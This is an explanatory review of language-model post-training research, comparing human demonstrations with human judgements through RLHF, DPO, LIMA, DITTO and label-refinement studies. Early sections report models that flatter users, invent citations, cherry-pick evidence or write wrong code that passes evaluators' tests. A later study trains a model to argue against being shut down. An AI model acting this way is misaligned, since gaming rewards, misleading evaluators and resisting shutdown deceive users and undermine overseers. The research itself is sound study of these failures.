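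The training data was probably part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Answers with lists may often be better organised, and the reward model then learns to reward the list itself. Adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version loses partly corrected the bias, reducing the contradictions to 32.5%. For flattery, the reward models' choices were close to people's, but commercial language models acting as judges chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

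### Wrong answers that persuade

Small biases become more serious when training searches for answers that exploit them. Bai and colleagues told annotators that lying isn't helpful, yet the annotators often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that invented references are hard to train away because someone has to check them to tell them from real ones, and checking takes the most work.

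Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at this kind of deception. They trained one small model to answer questions about stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how their evaluators checked code. People then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

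| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. On the stories, they learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' simple tests despite being wrong.

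Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models hadn't seen the stories at all. Under these conditions, a model can't learn to answer correctly and can raise its score only by sounding right. They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave the full stories to both the reward model and the language model. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

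When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains why the original model didn't improve, but not why accuracy fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

In a reply printed with an earlier version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, the original researchers argued that the missing stories were realistic because people with little time can't read long sources either, and because many developers' training software also shortens long texts. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers after training still stands. But it applies to RLHF when neither the model nor its judge has the information needed to be right. That can happen with hard, vague tasks, and it would be a mistake to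 read the percentages as typical of RLHF.

### Training too hard against a reward model

Over-optimisation occurs when a model's reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. Measuring it with people would require a vast number of judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They fitted smaller reward models to comparisons labelled by the large one. They then trained language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the scores from both the small and large models.

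The score from the smaller reward model went on rising, but true quality rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve of true quality was close to

R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The peak comes at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, true quality has risen by 1.00 at d = 1 and reaches its maximum of 1.79 near d = 4.5. By d = 8, the gain has fallen to 1.35, and by d = 12 it has almost disappeared. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early: it didn't give better true quality at the same distance from the starting model.

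Bai and colleagues looked for the same effect with human data. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a language model against one and scored its answers with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. This test can detect when a model exploits accidental errors in one reward model, but not when it exploits the annotators' biases, because both halves of the data contain them.

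### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the company wrote that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

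Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The doubts of a few testers were more informative than the approval of many users, which is unsurprising if OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval.

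The OpenAI case shows that a flattering model can pass a developer's usual checks and reach the public. It is weaker evidence about paid annotators. Chandna and colleagues accept that models in real products have learned to mislead users, but they stress that feedback from users differs in important ways from feedback from annotators. OpenAI also didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of users' votes.

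### How reliable demonstrations are

Demonstrations of vague tasks have no equivalent of an agreement rate because good ones can differ so much in wording. Someone has to judge their quality, and the result depends on the judge's reliability as well as the writer's.

When researchers have asked annotators to compare human writing with models' answers, the human writing hasn't done especially well. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to produce model conversations, and annotators preferred the trained model's answers about 57% of the time. They warned against assuming that the result would hold for real tasks. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers also preferred models' answers to the reference texts in their datasets, which included professionally written news summaries. Neither study shows whether the human texts were worse or the annotators were rewarding a polished, confident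 style that models have learned to produce.

Some supposedly human demonstrations may come from language models. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. From keystroke records and a program that detects generated text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study had only 44 workers, and chatbots were already good at summarising, so the proportion may not apply to carefully vetted annotators. A pasted answer isn't necessarily bad, but a developer who trains on it pays human rates to imitate another company's model. Annotators can ask a chatbot for a judgement just as easily, and a judgement recorded as a click leaves no text for a detector to examine.

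## Experiments that compare demonstrations with judgements

The best-known early evidence for training on judgements comes from summaries of Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts as demonstrations. They trained models to imitate these summaries, then trained some of them further with RLHF on annotators' comparisons. Annotators then compared the models' summaries with the Reddit users' own. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, but those of an imitation-only model ten times its size only 43% of the time. A perfect imitator would be preferred about half the time, so after RLHF, annotators on average preferred the smaller model's summaries to the ones it had first learned to imitate.

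The RLHF models also wrote longer summaries, which explained part of the preference. After an adjustment for length, annotators still preferred summaries by a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model to those by the Reddit users about 65% of the time. Without training on news, the RLHF models also produced summaries of news articles that were nearly as good as the human-written reference summaries.

Beating these human summaries is less impressive than it sounds because Reddit users' summaries are often poor, as Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. In their project, also at OpenAI, a model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised those summaries until it had covered the whole book. Paid annotators read the same books and wrote summaries that scored far higher on average than the model's. Only a little over 5% of the best model's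 summaries scored 6 out of 7.

### What each stage added to InstructGPT

In InstructGPT's most famous result, annotators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model had been trained on both demonstrations and judgements, and GPT-3 on neither, so the result shows the value of the two together.

Ouyang and colleagues also compared the intermediate stages. Plain GPT-3 did worst. It did better with a few worked examples in its prompt, better again after SFT on demonstrations, and best after reinforcement learning on judgements. Annotators preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, to GPT-3 with worked examples 71% of the time, and to the SFT model 73% of the time.

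The last figure is the most relevant, because InstructGPT started from an SFT model and differed from it mainly in its further training on judgements. But the figures can't show what share of the total improvement came from each stage. The SFT model ranked above GPT-3 with worked examples, so InstructGPT should have beaten the SFT model less often than it beat GPT-3 with worked examples. It beat the SFT model slightly more often, though the difference is within the margins of error.

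The choice of demonstrations mattered too. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections that turn standard language-processing tests into instructions, using about a million examples from each. Both models did worse than the SFT model trained on about 13,000 prompts. Public collections favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

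Training on judgements also lowered performance on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. The researchers greatly reduced this drop by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

In both projects, the models trained on judgements were also trained on the demonstrations. They used more human data in total, which may explain some of their advantage. Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiment has the same imbalance.

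The evaluators also had much in common with the annotators who supplied the comparisons. If annotators reward length or a confident tone during training, evaluators with the same tastes will rate the resulting model highly. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with people who had supplied no training data and got similar results. This makes it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely learned particular annotators' quirks, but it doesn't rule out biases that most people share.

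Because RLHF started from an SFT model, these experiments test adding judgements to demonstrations, not replacing one with the other. Judgements also influenced InstructGPT's SFT model, because the researchers chose the final version by its score from the reward model, which was trained on judgements.

A fair comparison would start from one base model and one set of prompts. The same annotators would spend equal paid time producing each kind of data, and the researchers would tune each training method with equal care. They would train one model on demonstrations alone, one on judgements alone and one on a mixture. People who had supplied no training data would evaluate the models' answers, with enough time to check facts. No published experiment seems to do all of this, but two come fairly close.

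### The same annotators and equal time

Wu and colleagues had the same trained annotators write summaries of book passages and compare the model's summaries. They found that a comparison took about a third as long as a demonstration. They trained three versions of a 6-billion-parameter model, on a quarter, half and all of the demonstrations. They then trained the first two further with RLHF, using about as many comparisons for each as it had demonstrations.

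The table converts the total human time into the number of demonstrations annotators could have written in that time.

| Data for the RLHF model | Human time, in demonstrations | Data for the model it was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | about 6,700 | 10,000 demonstrations | About equal |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | about 13,300 | 20,000 demonstrations | RLHF model significantly better |

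The RLHF models did as well or better with a third less human time. More demonstrations gave diminishing returns, so comparisons became a better use of annotators' time once the model could summarise fairly well. This is the best direct evidence that, for a vaguely defined task, collecting judgements is a more efficient use of human time than collecting demonstrations.

However, the experiment covered only one task and included no model trained on judgements alone. The time advantage would also shrink if annotators had to justify every choice in writing, as they did for HelpSteer3.

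### Dividing a fixed budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) included models trained only on comparisons. They trained each model on between 100 and 20,000 examples, of which all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none were demonstrations. The rest were comparisons, which they used for DPO. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on four tasks: summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

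Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. LIMA, a 2023 model that Meta fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations, is at the edge of that range. With more examples, mixtures of demonstrations and comparisons worked better, and these often contained more comparisons than demonstrations. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

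Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered a problem with a single word or phrase, whereas the preferred answers reasoned step by step. As theory predicts for training with a KL penalty, DPO struggled to teach a format that the starting model rarely used. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on demonstrations before DPO improved results by 15 to 20% on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Larger models did learn to summarise and follow instructions from comparisons alone when given enough of them.

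The failure in mathematics may be specific to DPO on fixed comparisons, since DeepSeek-R1's developers had already improved a base model's reasoning without demonstrations by checking its answers and rewarding correct ones.

These results are based on demonstrations and comparisons costing the same. Raghavendra and colleagues also cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written demonstration and $0.67 for a human comparison. At most of the price ratios they tried, the best plan was still a few demonstrations followed by mostly comparisons. In mathematics, though, the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

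The study included over 1,000 training runs, but it has limits as a test of human data. GPT-4o produced the mathematics data and judged the summaries and helpful answers. The summarising demonstrations were again Reddit users' own summaries, while trained annotators had made the comparisons, so the two kinds of data differed in how carefully people made them as well as in form.

### New prompts and less varied answers

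*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT and RLHF models on summarising and following instructions. The RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar prompts, and their advantage grew as the prompts became less like the training data. But their answers were much less varied. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the research, also finds that RLHF models perform well on new prompts but concentrate their probability on a few likely answers.

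The earlier example of three condolence notes shows why variety falls. The starting model wrote stiff, plain and warm notes with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so two notes for the same prompt would be of the same kind 38% of the time. After training with β = 0.5, the probabilities were 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, and two notes would be of the same kind 67% of the time. The shift in probability toward warm notes increased warmth and reduced variety.

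Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because it came from the SFT model imitating clumsy writers. Variety matters more when a user wants several ideas to choose from, or when a dozen colleagues ask the same model for a condolence note to the same person. *RLHF Deciphered* adds that a model's probabilities may become a worse guide to how likely its answers are to be right.

RLHF normally starts from a model already trained with SFT, so better performance on new prompts is a benefit of using both stages. It doesn't show that a model trained only on judgements would generalise better than one trained only on demonstrations.

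### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

Chu and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim in the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained models to play a card game, in which the player combines four cards to make 24, and to navigate city streets, then tested them under different rules. In the card game, for example, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Performance under the changed rules fell as SFT continued, but reinforcement learning improved it.

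The reinforcement learning used rewards from a program that checked every answer, so no annotator judged anything. The experiment therefore compares two training methods and can't show whether human judgements generalise better than human demonstrations.

Later papers dispute the claim that reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that plain SFT can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, or better, when the training data are suitable. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar success with varied prompts and demonstrations that include written-out reasoning. Varied prompts would plausibly help in the card game, because if every training prompt states the same rule, a model can succeed without using it, and the demonstrations don't train the model to use it.

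*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues used synthetic tasks and didn't train on long written-out reasoning. Many other comparisons measured how much a model forgot during fine-tuning, which is different from whether it learned something that transfers to new problems.

The methods also differ in how much data they use. During reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and a program marks them all, while SFT often uses a much smaller fixed set. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested the effect of this difference on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. SFT generalised much better when it used as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced. When the researchers matched the total number of attempts, including failed ones, SFT generalised as well as reinforcement learning. It generalised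 better than reinforcement learning when trained on a careful mixture of answers from different sources.

The original slogan is therefore too broad. But the replies don't support the use of human demonstrations, because a model can write many more answers than annotators can. The survey also finds that SFT before reinforcement learning helps mainly when the base model is weak, and can do harm when the model is already strong.

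### Using judgements to repair demonstrations

Judgements can also improve a model by improving the demonstrations it is trained on. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt tested this for tasks on which people make many mistakes in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025). In most experiments, a small language model stood in for the unreliable annotator. It wrote demonstrations for a larger model, and another version of the small model compared answers.

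The larger model became more accurate than the demonstrations it had learned from, though less accurate than it would have been with correct ones. DPO on the unreliable comparisons then gave little or no improvement. The model learned to exploit the judge's errors when the KL penalty was weak, and when the penalty was strong it stayed too close to the SFT model to unlearn the mistakes it had copied from the demonstrations.

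Iterative label refinement uses the comparisons differently:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune one model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it didn't train on, so that it can't just repeat a memorised mistake.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration if the new answer wins, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round.
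5. Fine-tune the original base model from scratch on the repaired dataset.

The judge doesn't have to be very good. Suppose that for each of 100 prompts, either the demonstration or the new answer is correct, but not both, and that 40 of the demonstrations are correct. If the judge picks the correct answer 70% of the time, and the limit is high enough to allow every replacement, the repaired set will have 70 correct demonstrations.

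On school mathematics problems, with a 2-billion-parameter model supervising a 7-billion-parameter one, the larger model's accuracy was:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Three versions of DPO designed to cope better with flawed comparisons did little better than the original. Label refinement also beat DPO in tests on database code and on following instructions safely. The judgements were essential, since performance fell when the researchers replaced demonstrations with new answers without comparing them. DPO did improve the model when they used a perfect judge, so its failure depended on the quality of the comparisons.

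Ye and colleagues then repeated the test with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. One worker who was asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method, described an unmapped forest of trees. Another worker later chose a model's correct explanation to replace that answer. After two rounds with Llama 3 70B, label refinement again beat DPO in an evaluation by GPT-4o.

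The results with people most resembled the simulations that combined bad demonstrations with good comparisons. The workers seem to have judged better than they wrote, even in a hurry. The study therefore supports judgements as a source of information. It also suggests that imitation can be a better way to use them, but the only alternative it tested was DPO, and a separate reward model might have worked better. Annotators under time pressure also make different mistakes from annotators given a task they can't do at all.

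### Turning a few demonstrations into comparisons

*Show, Don't Tell* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, a method designed to teach a model one person's way of writing from fewer than ten examples. DITTO makes comparisons out of these demonstrations.

The model first trains briefly on the demonstrations with SFT. It then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and the method ranks each demonstration above the model's answers. After a round of DPO on these comparisons, the model writes new answers and the process repeats. The method also ranks answers from newer versions of the model above those from older versions, on the assumption that the newer ones are better, so nobody has to judge any of the pairs. In each batch, 70% of the comparisons pair a demonstration with an answer from the current model, 20% pair a demonstration with an answer from an earlier model, and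 10% pair answers from two versions of the model.

Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, for each of 20 writers of emails, blog posts and news articles, using seven examples per writer. GPT-4 then compared texts from two methods at a time and chose the one that sounded more like the writer. In a second test, 16 people each provided four example emails and judged the results themselves. The table gives each method's average win rate against the others.

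| Method | Emails and blogs, GPT-4 as judge | News, GPT-4 as judge | Emails, users as judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with examples in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 72.1% |

DITTO and SFT used the same human examples, so the extra comparisons and the different training method explain the gain. In a separate test on the emails and blogs, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the model generated all its answers at the start instead of generating new ones as it improved.

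One of the researchers also compared the two kinds of data directly, by writing four demonstrations and judging 500 pairs of the model's answers. DPO on all 500 judgements didn't match DITTO on the four demonstrations, even when the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on those demonstrations. If neither answer in a pair sounds like the person judging them, the choice gives little information about how that person writes.

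This result comes from one person and only 20 test pairs, but it shows that judgements don't always take less human effort than demonstrations, even on a vague task. The task is also unusual among vague tasks because a person's own emails define the style the model should learn, so it is reasonable to treat them as better than anything the model writes. That assumption can fail when the goal is general quality. Meta's researchers found that their model often wrote as well as their annotators, and in such cases DITTO would train a model to avoid good answers.

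## Experiments on how many demonstrations a pretrained model needs

DITTO could teach a model one person's email style from seven examples, presumably because the model already knew how to write emails. The superficial alignment hypothesis extends this idea to everything an assistant does. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people. If they are right, a small set of demonstrations should be enough for post-training.

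### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 demonstrations and no judgements. They took 800 of these from existing sources: 400 highly rated answers from the question site Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from an older dataset. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers were similar in style.

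Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts, most of them vague, such as requests for advice. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA and DaVinci003 had different base models, so the last result doesn't show that 1,000 demonstrations are better than RLHF. A closer comparison was with the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations. Crowdworkers also preferred LIMA's answers to that model's, but a language model had written Alpaca's demonstrations, so the two datasets differed in quality as well as size.

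In separate tests, training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers did not improve the scores ChatGPT gave its responses. Filtering the training answers for quality raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from conversations. LIMA's training set contained none, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they added 30 dialogues and trained it again from the base model, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues are far too few to teach conversation from scratch, so the base model must already have had most of the ability. However, the test included only ten conversations for each version.

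### Three examples in a prompt

If demonstrations only select a format, a good prompt might do the same without any training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had post-trained models write answers, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token given the text before it. For Llama 2, the base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were mostly in words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and were concentrated near the start of the answer.

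These percentages understate the importance of post-training. The base model was always continuing text that the post-trained model had begun, and a few early tokens can determine the rest of an answer. A model that starts with "I cannot" will go on to refuse, even if the base model would have predicted every later word.

The second experiment avoids this problem because the base model wrote the whole answer. Lin and colleagues gave it a prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The table gives the average scores.

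| Base model | Simple prompt | URIAL prompt | Developer's post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, three examples did slightly better than the developers' post-training. But the researchers had modelled those examples on ChatGPT's style, with numbered lists and a closing summary, and language models used as judges may favour that style regardless of an answer's quality. Most of the prompts were also vague. Lin and colleagues say that models may still need fine-tuning for mathematics, programming and agent tasks.

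### Style without accuracy

Many developers in 2023 fine-tuned open models on answers from ChatGPT, hoping to copy its abilities cheaply. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on base models of up to 13 billion parameters, using up to 150 million tokens of conversations and answers, most of which users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

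Results differed on tests with answer keys. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. But the model's style came to match ChatGPT's closely, and in one set of measurements the share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The crowdworkers had apparently judged the style and missed the errors.

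Training on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers like those in the test raised the score to 27. Both changes may be partly due to format, because the test requires a few exact words and ChatGPT tends to write paragraphs. Gudibande and colleagues also found that a larger base model helped much more than additional imitation data. They therefore agree with Zhou and colleagues that ability comes mainly from pretraining, but they object to assuming that a model is a good assistant because it sounds like one.

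Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenged the claim that a few examples are enough. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, multi-step factual questions or following instructions. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. When GPT-4o sorted the models' mistakes in mathematics and factual questions, errors of format had almost stopped falling after 100 examples, but errors of reasoning continued to fall.

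They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the mathematics-trained model solved 46.5%. But when they asked GPT-4o which answer was better, it chose the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model's 0.24% of the time.

The two camps disagree partly because they measured different things. The evidence that few demonstrations suffice came mostly from vague tasks, where people or language models judged the answers, while the evidence that more demonstrations help came from checkable tasks. Vague tasks may need fewer demonstrations, but if the judges responded mainly to style, their scores would also stop rising once the style was right. The rising accuracy on checkable tasks doesn't show whether the extra examples taught a new ability or brought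 out an existing one that was hard to elicit.

### A thousand reasoning demonstrations

Two projects found that small datasets could also be enough for hard mathematics, where answers can be checked. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on solutions with long written reasoning. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 problems, with solutions from human experts and from models such as DeepSeek-R1. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 questions, with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini.

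On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the LIMO model scored 57.1%, up from 16.5% before training. The s1 model rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and reached 56.7% when the researchers made it think longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The competition has only 30 problems, and the two papers report scores ten points apart for the same starting model, so small differences between scores mean little.

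Only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's training set were correct, so the model evidently didn't learn mathematics by copying right answers. It seems to have learned to reason at length and check its work, using mathematics it already knew. LIMO tested this explanation by training an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. The older model, which had seen much worse mathematical data in pretraining than the newer one, scored 10.0%.

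*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) restates the conclusion that such results reveal reasoning ability latent in the pretrained weights. But both projects started from a model that its developer had already post-trained, so they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the earlier post-training.

It is also unclear whether a thousand examples are enough for a model to reach its best performance. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 of their examples, the model scored 53.3% on AIME, but the test has so few problems that the true result could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 20 points better than training on a thousand. Their paper also lists a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples, which scored 72.6%.

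### Measuring adaptation in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that the dispute persisted because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They replace these terms with a quantity that can be expressed in bits. The complexity of a task T at score δ is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that score:

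C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same, when the program can also use a model with weights θ

The second definition doesn't count the model's weights towards the length. The difference between the two quantities is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

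No algorithm can find the shortest program in general. The researchers therefore built many programs and used the shortest that reached each score, which gives an upper limit on the complexity. Their programs adapted the model in three ways:

- **Prompting:** the program stores instructions or examples and puts them in the model's prompt.
- **Training on stored data:** the program stores demonstrations and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
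- **Adding weights:** the program stores a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that someone has already trained.

The programs use the model to compress any text they store, so a demonstration adds more to a program's length when the model assigns it a lower probability. A token with probability p under the model takes about −log₂ p bits, which is its SFT loss measured in bits. A 40-token condolence note would take 80 bits, or 10 bytes, if the model gave each token a probability of 0.25, and about 266 bits if it gave each token a probability of 0.01.

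Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured performance on school mathematics (GSM8K), English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as "do not use commas". They used base versions of SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3, with 7 or 32 billion.

| Base model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | 545 bytes | 72.2% |
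| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, mathematics | 625 kilobytes | 67.6% (its best) |
| Olmo 3 7B, instructions | 3.1 megabytes | 68.5% (its best) |
| SmolLM3 3B, mathematics | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4% (its best) |

Without adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program shorter than this paragraph raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, but raising it another six percentage points required a program about 275 times as long. These results reconcile most of the earlier findings. Zhou and colleagues were right that a little information can produce a large improvement, and Raghavendra and colleagues were right that performance can keep improving with much more. The original hypothesis did not account for how the amount of information needed depends on the target score.

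Post-training made good performance much easier to reach. After Olmo 3 7B and SmolLM3 had been through their developers' full post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes brought almost no further gain. SmolLM3's best mathematics score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Olmo 3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens, far more than a thousand examples would contain. It also included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of the effect.

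The gigabyte figure in the table is probably much too high. It is about the size of a complete new set of weights for SmolLM3. The mathematics training data compresses to about 4 megabytes, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training could in principle be far shorter.

Program length also doesn't measure how many demonstrations a developer needs, because a short program can take a lot of data to find. The researchers trained their adapters on the full datasets, including 395,000 examples for mathematics, but counted only the finished adapter towards program length. They used software to score every task, so the study didn't measure the complexity of vague tasks. Translation comes closest to a vague task, because a sentence has many good translations, but the researchers scored it by word overlap with a reference translation.

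### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, the last of which produces the probabilities for the next token. If demonstrations mainly teach format, one might expect fine-tuning to change mostly the last layers. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, which compares base and fine-tuned versions of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used a measure of similarity on which 1 means the two versions have the same internal structure. In the largest model, it stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the end.

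However, the layers that change most may not be the most useful ones to train. When the researchers trained an adapter on the middle layers alone, the model solved 37.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 28% for an adapter on every layer. Adapters on only the first or last fifth of the layers did worse. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that retraining only a model's output layer wasn't enough for reasoning tasks. Demonstrations of mathematics therefore seem to change more than the wording of the answer, even if they add little mathematical knowledge.

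### Demonstrations written by another model

Demonstrations can also make a model worse at things they don't cover. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied this in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* by training Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animal welfare or to argue against being shut down, two vague traits that language models scored. They made two versions of the training data from the same GPT-4.1 answers. GPT-4.1 rewrote the answers for one version to make the reasoning more explicit, and Qwen3.5-4B rewrote them for the other.

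GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the traits more strongly than the student model's own rewrites, but they lowered its accuracy more on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also reduced accuracy, while rewrites by a larger Qwen model did about as little harm as the student's own. The loss of accuracy seems to have depended on how close the text was to what the student would have written, rather than on how capable the writer was.

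In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on answers written by Claude and found a partial remedy. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated prompts restored most of the lost accuracy and kept the new behaviour. Using Claude Sonnet's answers to those prompts instead didn't help.

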